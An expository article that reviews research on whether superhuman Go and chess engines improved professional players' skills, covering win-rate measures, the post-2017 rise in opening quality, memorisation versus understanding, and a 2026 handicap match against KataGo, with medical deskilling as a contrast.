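# Cases where superhuman AI made human experts better rather than worse

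## What does it mean for an AI to make an expert better?

A superhuman AI outperforms the best humans at a defined task, though not necessarily at anything else. Such systems exist for chess, the board game Go and a growing number of other tasks, and human experts still work in most of these fields. Some experts have become better at their work since AI overtook them, while other professionals seem to have become worse after starting to use an AI tool.

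Go is the best-measured case of improvement. In March 2016 AlphaGo, a program from Google DeepMind, beat Lee Sedol, one of the strongest players in the world, by four games to one. Lee said afterwards, "AlphaGo made me realize that I must study Go more" (quoted in Scientific American's *AI’s Victories in Go Inspire Better Human Game Playing*). Professionals began to study with similar programs, and the quality of the moves they played without a computer's help rose after decades of little change. Colonoscopy, the examination of the bowel with a camera, is a contrasting case. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) reports that after AI became routine, experienced doctors in Poland found precancerous growths in a smaller share of the patients they examined without it than they had before it arrived.

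### Four things "better" can mean

The claim that AI has made someone better at a job can mean at least four things, and evidence for one is often irrelevant to the others.

In the simplest sense, an AI makes an expert better by raising their *assisted performance*, which is how well they do while the AI is available. Researchers measure this in trials by switching the tool on for some cases and off for others. *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy* (Zhou, 2025) cites a pooled analysis of 44 randomised trials in which doctors found growths in 44.7% of patients with the software on and in 36.7% with standard colonoscopy.

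*Unaided performance* is how well the same person does without the AI, and it can fall while performance with the AI rises. Suppose a radiologist reads 100 scans, each with one tumour. On her own she finds 80. A new program finds 85 by itself. She accepts everything it finds and catches 7 of the 15 tumours it misses, so together they find 92. A year later, an updated version finds 91 by itself. She has stopped searching the scans closely and catches only 3 of the 9 it misses, for a total of 94. When the hospital turns the program off, she finds 72, down from her original 80.

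| Tumours found, out of 100 | Program alone | Radiologist with program | Radiologist alone |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| At the start | 85 | 92 | 80 |
| A year later | 91 | 94 | 72 |

A hospital that looks only at the middle column would be pleased, even though her own skill has fallen by a tenth. The loss matters when the program fails, but it also matters on ordinary days, because the hospital still needs her to catch the tumours that the program misses. She used to catch nearly half of those and now catches a third. Chess offers a real example of this split between performance with AI and skill without it. Krakowski, Luger and Raisch (2023), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Changing Sources of Competitive Advantage*, compared the same players in conventional tournaments and in tournaments where each player had help from a chess program, and treated success in the two as different abilities.

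Only the last column shows the fall, and filling it in requires testing the radiologist without the program. A *withdrawal test* measures unaided performance after a period of AI use and compares the result with people who did not use the AI, or with the same people earlier. Both comparisons can mislead. The radiologist might find 72 tumours this year against 80 last year because this year's scans were harder, or do worse than a colleague who never had the program because she was always less skilled. Randomly assigning people to use the AI or not, and measuring their performance before and after, solves most of these problems, but few studies of working professionals do this.

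The choice of comparison also determines which harms a test can detect. *Deskilling* is the loss of a skill a person already had, through disuse or reliance on a tool. *Never-skilling* is the failure to acquire a skill because a tool did the work that would have taught it. *Rethinking AI in clinical decision support* credits the physicians Berzin and Topol with introducing both terms, along with *mis-skilling*, which means learning something wrong by accepting an AI's errors. A before-and-after test can detect deskilling, but it is nearly useless for never-skilling because a trainee who never had the skill has no earlier score to fall from. Detecting never-skilling requires a comparison with trainees who learned without the tool. Never-skilling occurs mostly during training, but the same paper points out that a generally experienced doctor may still meet a kind of case for which she has never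 built up the relevant knowledge.

AI can also add new knowledge to a field, regardless of its effect on any one person's skill. Go players learn joseki, established sequences of opening moves in a corner of the board that players regard as fair to both sides. One joseki begins with an invasion deep in the opponent's corner, and textbooks had long called it unsuitable for the opening because it gave the opponent too much influence over the rest of the board. AlphaGo played the invasion early and left out several customary follow-up moves, which kept most of the gain and gave the opponent less influence. *Innovations of AlphaGo* (Baker and Fan, 2017) describes the stir this caused among professionals, at least one of whom had already tried it in an official game. Anyone can learn such a discovery by reading about it, but they may not understand why it works or be able to use it well against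 an opponent who departs from the expected reply.

The last consideration is the *health of the field as a whole*: whether its members still try different things, and whether new experts keep emerging. Novelty, which is how far a decision departs from what anyone did before, is easy to confuse with diversity, which is how much people differ from one another at a given time. If every professional adopts the same new opening in the same season, novelty rises and diversity falls. *Opening strategies in the game of go from feudalism to superhuman AI* (Beheim, 2025) studied 118,348 games from 1600 to 2024 and found that the diversity of opening moves had recently declined. It ties the decline to a shift from many small groups of players to a few large ones, and finds that AI caused only a modest and short-lived disturbance. A drop in diversity after 2016 is therefore not by itself evidence that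 AI harmed the field.

The supply of new experts is harder to measure. Egri-Nagy and Törmänen (2020), in *The Game Is Not over Yet*, warn that many Go teachers may lose their livelihood, because players can now settle arguments about a position with a phone instead of paying a teacher. Teachers can also explain why a move is good, which the programs cannot do. A field could in principle lose that ability to explain even as every current professional's results improved.

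### From chess computers to general-purpose models

An *engine* is a program that plays a board game and scores its positions and moves. The history of engines matters here mainly because it shows when human play might have changed. *Computers and chess masters* (Bilalić, Graf and Vaci, 2024) traces that history in chess, and *How Does Artificial Intelligence Improve Human Decision-Making?* (Choi, Kang and colleagues, 2023) traces the arrival of public engines in Go.

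| Year | Event |
| --- | --- |
| 1977 | Chess computers go on sale; they are too weak to be of much use to elite players |
| 1997 | IBM's Deep Blue beats the world chess champion, Garry Kasparov, over six games |
| Early 2000s | Top players report that they can no longer beat the best engines on an ordinary PC |
| 2016 | AlphaGo beats Lee Sedol at Go |
| 2017 | The public Go engine Leela adopts AlphaGo's kind of learning in February; in December DeepMind presents AlphaZero, one method that masters Go, chess and shogi (Japanese chess) |
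| 2018–2020 | Engines of the AlphaZero type reach ordinary chess players, and the leading chess engine, Stockfish, takes up neural networks |
| 2026 | General-purpose AI models solve open research problems |

Professionals could not train with AlphaGo after its famous win in Seoul, because DeepMind published a description of the program but never released it. They had to wait about eleven months for a public engine that could beat them, and wider use took longer still. In early 2019, Egri-Nagy and Törmänen's university students watched an instructor demonstrate AI analysis on a single dedicated computer. By the second half of 2020, the server they played on had it built in. Studies that date "the arrival of AI" to the Seoul match therefore examine the shock of losing, which is a slightly different subject from the practice with a tool examined in studies that date it to Leela.

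The last row of the table differs in kind from the others because general-purpose models work across many subjects. AlphaZero's method worked for three games, but *Learning to Play* (2026) notes that a network trained on chess cannot play Go well. In *From games to biology and beyond* (2026), Hassabis, who leads DeepMind, presents AlphaGo's win as the sign that the techniques were ready for scientific problems. However, science has no equivalent of a tournament where researchers must work without AI, so it is much harder to tell whether the researchers' own ability has grown or only the AI's.

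### Why board games are the best place to look

Tournament play in Go and chess provides most of what an experiment on this question would need. Choi and colleagues point out that archives hold the complete sequence of moves for all major Go games of the last few decades, and that professionals are not allowed to use an engine or any other aid during a match. Every official game is therefore close to a withdrawal test, which measures how well experts perform once the AI is taken away. An engine can also score games played before it existed. *Superhuman Artificial Intelligence Can Improve Human Decision Making by Increasing Novelty* (2023), by Minkyu Shin and colleagues, applies one standard to more than 5.8 million moves from 1950 to 2021. Nothing comparable exists for medicine, where a patient's record holds only a handful of decisions, often with no agreed right answer for any of them.

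The records show what each player did at the board but not how the player trained at home. Choi and colleagues therefore could not observe who had used an engine or how much, and had to rely on stand-ins such as age. Records of online games are even less trustworthy because, Egri-Nagy and Törmänen report, cheating with engines has become rampant online.

In Go, two players take turns placing black and white stones on the crossings of a grid of 19 by 19 lines. Stones do not move once placed, but a player can capture enemy stones by surrounding them completely. Whoever controls more of the board at the end wins. Black has the advantage of moving first, so White receives compensation points called komi, currently 6.5 under Japanese rules and 7.5 under Chinese rules. The half point prevents ties. In chess, each side moves several kinds of pieces and tries to trap the opposing king, and games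 between strong players often end in a draw.

### How an engine scores a human move

Modern engines learn to judge positions by *self-play*, in which a program plays against copies of itself instead of studying human games. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017) describes how AlphaZero does this. A neural network takes in a position and gives a probability for each possible move and a prediction *v* of how the game will end, from −1 (a loss) to +1 (a win). The network starts with random settings, so its first predictions are random too. Before each move, the program explores many continuations, mostly through moves that the network rates highly or that the search has seldom tried, and averages the predictions at the ends of those lines. After the game, training compares the result *z* with the earlier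 predictions and adjusts the network to reduce the squared error (*z* − *v*)². It also shifts the move probabilities toward the moves that the search favoured. Over many similar positions, the prediction with the smallest squared error is the average result, so *v* settles near that average. In Go, where there are no draws, the chance of winning is *p* = (1 + *v*)/2, so a *v* of 0.10 means 55%. KataGo, the open-source engine that Shin and colleagues used to score moves, predicts wins and losses in much the same way. In *Accelerating Self-Play Learning in Go*, Wu (2019) reports that it trained from random play for 19 days, playing 4.2 million games.

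Researchers can use such an engine to score any move. *Win-rate loss* is the engine's estimated chance of winning after its best move, minus its estimate after the move the human played. If the engine's best move would leave Black with a 55% chance of winning and the human, playing Black, chooses a move that leaves 52%, the loss is 3 percentage points. Averaging the loss over many moves gives a score for a game, a player or a whole year of professional play. Choi and colleagues found that before public engines arrived, professionals lost an average of 2.47 points per move in the opening, which they define as the first thirty moves of the game, fifteen by each player. The move in the example would have been slightly worse than that average. Chess researchers often use the same idea but measure the loss in pawns, as *Speed and quality of complex strategic decisions* does in one of its checks.

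This measure tracks agreement with the engine, which is not the same as beating people. The 55% comes from games in which the engine played both sides. Against a human opponent, the 52% move may well be better if it leads to a position that people find confusing, and a player who wins with such moves will score worse than his results deserve. The measure can also overrate players. Egri-Nagy and Törmänen describe players who memorise long engine sequences and no longer know what to do after a single unexpected reply. *Hybrid social learning in human-algorithm cultural transmission* notes that the match between human moves and the choices of an AlphaGo Zero-like program has risen steeply since 2017, and suggests that people may be copying. In *Training with AI*, Gaessler and Piezunka (2023) found that players with access to early chess computers improved overall but became less successful at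 punishing an opponent's blunders, presumably because the computers seldom made that sort of mistake.

Elo ratings, the obvious alternative, measure chess and Go players' results against one another, so they can't show whether the whole profession has improved. If every professional improved by the same amount in the same year, no rating would change. Measuring that improvement requires a standard from outside the profession, and engines provide a high one. Choi and colleagues put the best human Go players at an Elo rating of around 3,800 and recent engines far above 4,000. But they scored their games with Leela Zero, the same engine that South Korea's national team had used for training, so a player who had memorised the openings it rated highest would have done well on that test even without understanding them.

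## Did Go professionals play better after AlphaGo, and was AI the cause?

Professional Go players make better moves than they did before 2016, at least in the first fifty or so moves of a game. Three studies measured the change using separately collected sets of games and two different engines, and all found a clear improvement. AI was very probably the cause, but the evidence for this is less direct because nobody recorded which players trained with an engine, or how much.

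### Sixty-six flat years

*Superhuman Artificial Intelligence Can Improve Human Decision Making by Increasing Novelty* has the longest record, covering 1950 to 2021. It rates each move on a Decision Quality Index, which is 100 minus the move's win-rate loss as estimated by KataGo, so a move that matches KataGo's choice scores 100.

The researchers then took each player's median score for each year and estimated how much each year differed from 1950, holding each player's usual level constant. Without that control, the profession would seem to improve whenever stronger players joined or weaker ones retired, even if no individual got better. The resulting line is nearly flat for 66 years and rises sharply after 2016 and 2017. The flat part surprised the researchers, who had expected more progress before AI.

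They found one small exception. The first ten moves seem to have improved slightly in the 1980s and then got worse again. They suggest that players may have discovered better openings in those years and dropped them because they could not tell how good the openings were. This explanation is speculative but plausible. Before engines, players could judge a new opening only by discussing it and looking at the results of a few games, and those results also depended on many later moves.

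The later rise is modest in absolute terms. After AI arrived, the average move lost about 0.60 percentage points less than before. That average excludes the first move in each game that departed from all recorded games, and those moves improved more. The study covers only the first sixty moves of each game, so it can't show whether play after that improved.

### The years around the first public engine

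Choi and colleagues examine a shorter period in more detail, using Leela Zero to score the first thirty moves of 24,973 major games from 2015 to 2019. The sample covers 749,190 moves by 1,241 players. After controlling for who was playing, they found that the average loss per move fell by 0.756 percentage points after February 2017, when the first strong public engine appeared. This was a drop of about 30.5% from the earlier average of 2.47.

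The paper also gives a maximum fall of 1.3 points, "or 47.6%", but a fall of 1.3 from 2.47 would be about 53%. For 1.3 to be 47.6%, the starting loss would have to be about 2.73. That figure may belong to a subgroup, since Choi and colleagues calculate percentages from the earlier average of whichever players they are comparing.

The 1.3-point figure is probably the gain players had reached by the end of 2019, while 0.756 is the average over the whole period after the release. A second model fits one straight line to move quality before the release and another after it. The second line starts 1.007 points lower but gains an extra 0.116 points every quarter. By the end of 2019, the twentieth quarter in the data, the gain beyond the earlier trend is 0.116 × 20 − 1.007, or about 1.31 points. It is best not to rely on the percentage.

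Choi and colleagues also measured serious mistakes. They counted an *error* whenever a player's chance of winning dropped by at least ten percentage points from one of his moves to the next, and they called his biggest drop the *critical mistake*. Errors fell by 33.7%. Their estimates imply that a player used to make one error in about every six openings and now makes one in about every nine. The critical mistake shrank by 1.43 percentage points, or 21.9%.

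Most of the improvement must have come from small gains spread over many ordinary moves, rather than from these changes, which the paper describes as the main ways in which play improved. Over a player's fifteen opening moves, a gain of 0.756 points per move adds up to about 11 points. Errors fell by 0.055 per opening, so even if every avoided error had cost 20 points, that would explain only 1.1 of the 11.

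Players at all levels improved. Those in the top tenth cut their loss by up to 44.8% and those in the bottom fifth by up to 49.3%, so the gap between them narrowed a little. Age made a larger difference than skill level. Players younger than about 27 when the engine came out improved by 0.20 to 0.27 points more than older players, depending on what the model controls for. The improvement was greatest in games where both players were young.

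### Better openings, but not better middle games

Both of these studies cover only the early part of each game. *Measuring Human Adaptation to AI in Decision Making* (Shin, Kim and Kim, 2020) scored complete games, using Leela Zero to evaluate 1.3 million moves that Korean professionals played between January 2014 and March 2020. Two of the three researchers also worked on the 71-year study, so the projects are not fully independent.

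Human play looks worst in the middle of the game. In the opening, the stones are far apart and many moves are nearly as good as the best one. Later, players fight to keep groups of stones alive, and the best move is harder to find. Toward the end, few sensible moves are left, and the loss from imperfect moves shrinks again. After engines became public, this loss fell for roughly the first fifty moves. It did not visibly change from move 51 to move 140, where professionals lose the most and so have the most to gain.

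Choi and colleagues found a similar result using a different method. Younger players improved more than older ones by 0.203 points per move over the first 30 moves, but by only 0.050 over the first 180. If the extra gain had been confined to the first 30 moves, it would have averaged about 0.034 over 180. The higher observed figure implies that younger players also gained about 0.02 points per move more than older ones after move 30, roughly a tenth of their extra gain in the opening.

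Choi and colleagues attribute the quick fading of the benefit to uncertainty, which is greatest early in the game. With few stones on the board, there are so many possibilities that players used to rely on convention, so an engine's evaluation adds the most at this stage. Shin, Kim and Kim suggest that middle-game positions may be too complex, and vary too much between games, for players to draw general lessons from them. The two explanations are compatible. The pattern also fits a less flattering explanation, that openings are simply the part of the game players can memorize.

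Because the improvement was concentrated in the opening, its effect on results is limited. In Choi and colleagues' data, a player who opened one point per move better than usual was about 2.6 percentage points more likely to win. At that rate, a gain of 0.756 points per move is worth about two percentage points against an opponent who has not improved, whereas the engine's estimates imply about 11 percentage points. The lower figure is rough, because the 2.6 comes from a correlation and the score for a single opening is noisy. Still, a large gap between the two figures would be expected if most games between humans are decided after the opening. Korean professionals lost an average of 3.49 points per move over whole games, so they had many chances to lose a small early advantage.

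### Watching AlphaGo and using an engine

Leela Zero was released nineteen months after AlphaGo's victory in Seoul, and Shin, Kim and Kim used the interval to ask which event changed human play. During those months, professionals could not run AlphaGo, but they could study its public matches and, from May 2017, fifty games it had played against itself. Players argued at length about why it had played as it did, but their own play hardly improved.

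Professionals' play improved markedly after Leela Zero came out on 25 October 2017. Leela Zero and the study tools that developers built around it let players load any position, see several candidate moves with an estimated chance of winning for each, and follow the engine's predicted continuation. Players could also try their own moves and see how the estimate changed. Shin Jinseo, now the world's top-ranked player, told an interviewer in 2019 that he had used an engine since 2017, both to review positions and to predict opponents' opening moves.

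Shin, Kim and Kim conclude that people learn from an AI's reasoning and not from its actions alone. But a Go engine shows only numbers and sequences of moves, not the reasons for them. Players gained the ability to check any position they chose, including ones they had misplayed the day before. The timing may also have a simpler explanation. If professionals needed a year or two to absorb AlphaGo's games, some of the later improvement was a delayed effect of the matches.

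The dates also differ from those of Choi and colleagues, who place the turning point in February 2017, but both studies put most of the improvement in 2018 and 2019, when professionals had strong engines to work with. In Choi and colleagues' straight-line model, players had made less than a third of their eventual gain by the end of 2017. A model that assumes steady progress can't date a sudden jump, so neither study establishes exactly when the change began.

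### Could something else explain the improvement?

Almost all Go professionals started using AI engines at about the same time, so there is no large group of ordinary professionals without engines to compare them with. A simple comparison of play before and after 2017 would credit AI with the effects of anything else that changed. Coincidence is unlikely but possible, since the quality of play had stayed flat for 66 years and an unrelated cause would have had to improve it within two or three.

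Choi and colleagues tried to address this problem by comparing younger players, who probably used engines a lot, with older players, who probably used them less. Before the release, the two groups showed no difference in trend, which counts against the idea that younger players were already pulling ahead. Afterwards, the share of moves matching Leela Zero's top choice rose among younger players by 3.1 percentage points relative to the change among older players. The difference was 1.8 points for moves anywhere in the engine's top five, as one would expect if younger players had been studying its first choices in particular.

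Many older players presumably trained with engines too, so the comparison should understate the full effect of AI. It could also overstate part of that effect, because young players may pick up any new idea faster, including each other's.

The researchers made a similar comparison between countries. AlphaGo never played a match in Japan, and Google's index of search interest in the program was 4 for Japan, 92 for South Korea and 100 for China. Chinese and Korean players improved significantly more than Japanese players. But searches by the general public are a poor measure of how professionals train, and the three countries' leagues differ in other ways.

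Better evidence comes from professionals doing military service in South Korea, where men must serve for 18 to 24 months before they turn 29. During service, a professional can play in a tournament about once a month at most and has no time or computer to study with an engine. Shin, Kim and Kim identified players who were in service when the engines came out and who went without them for at least six months. These players showed no improvement. After October 2017, players with access cut their loss by 0.278 points more per move than the conscripts did (95% confidence interval roughly 0.09 to 0.46). Between AlphaGo's match and that date, the difference was only 0.076 points, too small to distinguish from zero.

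Military service might hold a player back for reasons unrelated to AI. The researchers ran the same comparison on players who served in 2015, before AlphaGo, and found no significant effect. That estimate has a margin of error of about 0.18 points, which rules out a large effect of service but not a smaller one that could account for part of the 0.278. Players also have some choice about when to serve, and those whose careers are going well may put it off. Conscripts lose regular contact with engine-trained opponents as well as with engines, so the comparison measures everything that AI changed in Korean Go, not just private study. Even so, conscripts are the closest thing to an untreated group that anyone has found, and the results suggest that AI helped professionals play better.

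Two of the studies used Leela Zero to score professionals' moves, but professionals also learned from it, so they could have raised their scores merely by imitating its play. The 71-year study used KataGo and still found a similar improvement, so Leela Zero's peculiarities can't by themselves explain the result. But both engines learned by self-play in much the same way, and they may share biases.

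Game results are the best check on whether engine scores measure playing strength. In Shin, Kim and Kim's data, winners lost an average of 3.43 points per move over roughly the first 150 moves, and losers 3.88, so engine scores track success between humans, although the difference is small. Choi and colleagues found that younger players won 53.1% of their games against older players in 2015 and 2016, and 58.5% from 2017 to 2019. Those results don't depend on an engine's judgment. Some of the increase may reflect older players getting older, and it shrinks to 2.4 percentage points with controls for the identity and ranking of the players. Better opening moves account for only about a fifth of that smaller increase.

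None of the three studies includes prize money in its models. Larger prizes would give players a reason to work on their whole game, but the improvement appears only in the early part of the game. The age comparison also removes the effect of anything that affected all players equally in a given quarter. The Kisei, a major sponsored tournament in Japan, began in 1977, and no lasting improvement in play followed.

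The arrival of talented newcomers is a weaker alternative explanation. Both the 71-year study and Choi and colleagues' main model compare players with their own past level, so a new generation that was stronger from the start could not produce the rise. This comparison does not remove the effect of young players improving during their careers, but young players in every generation since 1950 have tended to improve, and no earlier generation produced a comparable break in the trend.

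Professionals may also have improved because computer opponents are available at any time, which allows more practice. Choi and colleagues looked for an improvement after the 2015 release of Crazy Stone, a Go program far weaker than professionals, and found none. This suggests that the engine's strength matters and that extra games alone do not help. The test is weak, however, because their data begin in 2015, leaving little time before the release for comparison, and because professionals had less reason to practise with a program they could easily beat.

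Online play could have raised the scores in two ways. It gives players more opponents, but they had that advantage well before 2016. It also makes cheating easier, which is a problem for the most recent data. Shin, Kim and Kim describe a 13-year-old professional who used an engine in an online tournament game in September 2020, during the pandemic, and later confessed. Her average loss over the first fifty moves was 1.02 points in that game and 2.35 in her other games. The 71-year study runs to 2021, so its last two years may include some undetected cases. The other two studies end in December 2019 and March 2020, and they also show the improvement.

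The evidence that AI caused the improvement is therefore stronger than the evidence for how large its effect was. Comparisons between groups support a gain of 0.2 to 0.3 points per move. The larger estimate of 0.756 depends on the timing of the change and on the assumption that move quality would otherwise have stayed about the same, which is reasonable after 66 years of little change. Records of how much each player trained with an engine would test this assumption properly.

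### Shin Jinseo against KataGo

The result of a match against an engine does not depend on anyone's scoring of individual moves. Shin Jinseo lost to the Korean engine HanDol at the age of 18, and Aju News quoted him then as saying that his generation would find it "a little difficult" to win even if they worked hard. In July 2026 he beat KataGo by two games to one in Seoul, but he did not play on equal terms.

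KataGo gave him a two-stone handicap, which means that Black starts with two stones on the board and White moves first. Komi, the points White receives for moving second, gives a rough estimate of the handicap's value. If a komi of 6.5 points is fair, an empty board is worth 6.5 points to Black when Black moves first and −6.5 when White does, so the right to move is worth 13. A two-stone handicap is equivalent to Black playing, White passing and Black playing again, which puts Black about 6.5 + 13 = 19.5 points ahead. *受让两子，世界排名第一韩国棋手赢了AI* (2026), a report by the Chinese news site Guancha that relays the South Korean agency Yonhap, puts the lead at 18.5 points and Black's initial chance of winning at 99%.

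The organisers also limited the engine's thinking time. Shin Jinseo had five hours per game, then 30 seconds per move. KataGo had 20 seconds per move and, according to *韩国棋手申真谞九段，力克人工智能KataGo！* (2026) in the Guangzhou newspaper Yangcheng Evening News (羊城晚报), had to stop calculating while he was thinking. An engine usually plays somewhat worse with less time because it explores fewer continuations. It is unclear how much this weakened KataGo, so the match measures the gap between Shin Jinseo and a restricted version of the program.

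| Game | Date | Length | Result for Shin Jinseo | Points given back from an 18.5-point lead |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 17 July | 245 moves | Resigned | More than the whole lead |
| 2 | 19 July | 290 moves | Won by 4.5 | 14 |
| 3 | 21 July | 221 moves | Won by 11.5 | 7 |

In the Korean newspaper Segye Ilbo, 이 (2026), in *이세돌 이후 10년… 신진서도 넘지 못한 AI의 벽*, reported that Shin Jinseo lost the first game of the match, and 천 (2026), in *신진서, 카타고에 최종국 완승…역전극으로 '인간 희망' 쐈다*, attributed the loss to an early move by KataGo that Shin had not expected. Professionals have improved most in the opening, but an unfamiliar move there could still catch out the best of them.

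In the second game he changed his approach. He chose a long standard pattern that filled much of the board early, leaving KataGo less room to catch up, then tried to protect his lead. The plan nearly failed in the middle game, and he said he thought for a while that he was losing. In the third game he avoided complicated fighting and built a large area from the top of the board into the centre. Playing this way is sensible with an 18-point lead, but it is a different skill from finding the best move in an even position.

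The last column of the table shows how far he still was from the engine. In both of the games he won, KataGo outplayed him by more than the 6.5 points of komi, although only just in the third. Players take different risks when they start with a lead, so the margins might not be exactly the same in an even game, but they give no reason to think he would have won one. PC Gamer's headline, *Go grandmaster becomes first human to win series against advanced AI engine*, leaves out the handicap and could easily give the opposite impression. In the first game, even a 99% position was not safe for the strongest human player, because an engine's percentages are based on engine play on both sides.

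Shin Jinseo's wins were still an achievement. *'인류 대표' 신진서, 2점으로 AI 뛰어넘었다…혈투 끝에 4집반승* (천, 2026), Segye Ilbo's report on the second game, calls him the first professional to beat KataGo in an official game, and Yonhap noted that people in the Go world would have considered even one win a success. But three games by one player can't show that professionals in general have improved, or that training with engines made the difference. That would require a result from before 2016 against an equally strong engine at the same handicap, and no such engine existed. The closest available comparison is with KataGo's earlier two-stone games against professionals, which the engine won overwhelmingly, according to a 观察者网 report citing Chosun Ilbo. Professionals of recent years have also had engines to train with, so the result is better evidence of how Shin compares with his colleagues than of how today's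 players compare with those of 2015.

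## Did Go players gain understanding or copy the machine?

Go players did both, but the copying is easier to prove. Within a few years of the first public Go engines, professionals had dropped their favourite corner patterns and settled on a handful of new ones that engines rated highly. They also played better in positions that had never occurred before, which suggests understanding, but a player who had only memorised corner patterns would have improved in many of those positions too.

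A memorised move helps only when a player recognises the position, but a player who understands why the move works can find a similar one in a new position. Researchers have therefore looked for improvement in situations where memory should be of little use.

### Could players have memorised their better moves?

*Superhuman Artificial Intelligence Can Improve Human Decision Making by Increasing Novelty*, the 71-year study, considers two ways players might copy the engine. They might learn long sequences of moves from the start of the game, or the engine's best move for each position likely to come up. The researchers tested both ideas on the quality of moves and then on their novelty.

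The researchers first removed the moves that matched the top choice of the engine KataGo, about 40% of all human moves in the record. The other 60% still improved sharply after 2016, so players did not improve only by playing its top choice more often.

A player may have learned a move from an engine even if it isn't KataGo's top choice. In *Can superhuman AI help us improve?*, the blogger tuesdaybornwhale, a competitive Go player, argues that the early game almost always offers more than ten moves that engines and people rate as about equally good, and that strong players know how engines rate many of them. This test would count a memorised second choice as the player's own idea.

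Memorisation could also have changed which moves were left in the 60%. Suppose five of a player's moves differ from KataGo's choice and lose 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5 percentage points, so the median loss is 3. She then memorises KataGo's answer to the position where she lost 5. Her move there now matches KataGo's and drops out of the sample, so the median loss falls to 2.5. Her unmatched moves seem to have improved, although she plays the remaining four as before.

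The researchers found that move quality rose in the first twenty moves, as it would if players were copying, but also from move 21 to move 50. By move 21, 99% of games have produced a sequence that appears in no earlier game, so nobody could have memorised the whole position. This rules out the simplest kind of copying, in which players repeat an engine's game from the first move.

Players could still be copying one corner at a time. They usually settle the corners first, and what happens in one has little effect on the others until later. A player who knows 20 patterns for each of the four corners can play 20⁴, or 160,000, combinations from memory (fewer if mirror images count as the same). The blogger tuesdaybornwhale describes a practice game whose position at move 7 matched none in a database of 80,000 games. By move 36, neither player had made a move that he had not memorised in its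 local setting. This is a strong objection. Players still have to choose which pattern suits the rest of the board, but the blogger estimates that a typical game involves only five to ten real decisions before move 60.

The last test of quality looked at how players respond to surprises. If two players are reciting the same engine line and one leaves it, the other has to think. The researchers examined players' replies immediately after an opponent first departed from KataGo's choices, and found that these had improved as well. Professionals had evidently learned more than memorized sequences that work only while both sides follow them. But a player preparing for a tournament can also use an engine to look up replies to common departures. Many of the departures must have been to moves that KataGo rated almost as highly, and the player replying may have studied those just as carefully.

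Shin Jinseo's first game against KataGo in July 2026 is a small example of both understanding and copying. He said afterwards that an unexpected early move by KataGo had made all his preparation useless. According to Yangcheng Evening News, he still made no mistakes in the opening, and his first slip came at move 90.

### How far into the game does the improvement reach?

tuesdaybornwhale's broader complaint is that professionals have not improved after move 60, when they make most of the decisions that settle a game. On this reading, players copied the opening and learned nothing that helped them afterwards.

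The complaint seems to rest on a confusion about how the researchers counted moves. *Human Learning from Artificial Intelligence* (Shin, Kim and Kim, 2021), a later version of their study of Korean professionals, found an improvement in moves 1 to 50, but it counted each player's moves separately. Those moves therefore cover about the first 100 moves of the game, and games averaged 216. The 71-year study probably added to the confusion, because it cites this result as its reason for stopping at move 60 of the game.

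By move 100, groups of stones in different parts of the board have usually begun to affect one another, so memorised corner sequences are a less convincing explanation for players' improvement. Memorisation may still explain some of it, though, because Shin and colleagues found no visible gains in the second half of the game.

If professionals now make fewer small mistakes late in one-sided games, their average win-rate loss would barely fall. On tuesdaybornwhale's home computer, White's estimated chance of winning from an empty board is 44% with a komi of 6.5 and 60% with a komi of 7.5. A one-point mistake early in a close game can therefore lower a player's chance of winning by 16 percentage points. The same mistake makes much less difference once one side has a 90% chance of winning.

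### Did new moves make the difference?

The 71-year study also claims that players became more inventive. It measures this with a *Novelty Index*, which is 60 minus the number of the first move that produces a sequence not seen in any earlier game in the database. Games that depart from earlier play sooner therefore score higher. For example, a game scores 50 if some earlier game had the same first nine moves but none had the same first ten.

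The index rose sharply after AI arrived, which means players were departing from recorded sequences earlier in their games. It should have fallen slowly, because the database keeps growing and more sequences become familiar.

Players could have taken the new moves from engines. To check, the researchers looked only at novel moves that were not KataGo's first choice, and found that the index had risen for those too. They then had an engine play against itself and added 600,000 of its moves to the database, dated just before AI arrived, so that a move copied from those games would no longer count as novel. The rise hardly changed.

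This makes it unlikely that professionals were mostly replaying the engine's own games, but it is much weaker evidence against their copying moves they found while studying with an engine. At sixty moves per game, 600,000 moves make about 10,000 games, compared with nearly 98,000 human games in the database. The engine's games can cover only a small part of what professionals have explored at home. If a player enters an unusual opening, the engine may suggest a next move that never appears when it plays itself.

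The index also treats the whole board as one sequence, so a new combination of two old corner patterns counts as a novelty even if both players have memorized each pattern.

To connect novelty with quality, the researchers used a regression, a statistical model that estimates how each factor relates to an outcome while holding the others constant. The outcome is a move's score on the Decision Quality Index. Apart from controls for the player and the move number, the model is:

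quality = constant + 0.598 × *A* − 0.608 × *N* + 0.515 × *A* × *N*

Here *A* is 1 for moves made after AI arrived and 0 for earlier ones, and *N* is 1 for the novel move in each game and 0 for all others. The last term, the interaction, is how much more novel moves improved than other moves. The table compares each kind of move with an ordinary move before AI.

| | Ordinary move | Novel move | Gap |
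| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Before AI | 0 | −0.608 | 0.608 |
| After AI | +0.598 | 0.598 − 0.608 + 0.515 = +0.505 | 0.093 |
| Improvement | 0.598 | 1.113 | |

Before AI, a novel move, meaning one that departed from recorded play, was 0.608 percentage points worse than an ordinary move by the same player at the same stage of the game. After AI, the gap was 0.093 points, about 85% smaller. Novel moves improved almost twice as much as ordinary ones.

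Novel moves nevertheless account directly for only about 3% of the overall improvement. Each game has only one novel move by this definition, or about one move in sixty, so an improvement of 1.113 points in that move adds about 0.019 to the average. The total improvement is about 0.607. Novel moves could matter more if a good one makes the following moves easier to play well, but the regression does not test that. The paper's title includes the words "by increasing novelty", which is a stronger claim than this result can support.

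The regression also shows only an association. Players can now check new ideas at home and discard those the engine rates poorly. The new moves they play would then be better on average, even if they had no more ideas than before and understood them no better. The researchers leave open whether AI increased novelty and whether novelty then improved play.

### More new moves, fewer different ones

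Corner patterns provide the best evidence of copying. Choi, Kang and colleagues (2025), in *The dual edges of AI*, studied professional games from 2003 to 2021. From each game they recorded one standard pattern, the first eight alternating moves in the first corner where the players fought. Before the first public engine, the four most common patterns each year made up 8–13% of play. Afterwards the top four's share rose to as much as 37%. A pattern that had almost never occurred before became the most popular, reaching 18.7%, and the old favourites quickly went out of use.

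To take every pattern into account, they used the Herfindahl–Hirschman index, which economists use to measure how far a few firms dominate a market. It is the sum of the squared shares:

*H* = *s*₁² + *s*₂² + *s*₃² + …

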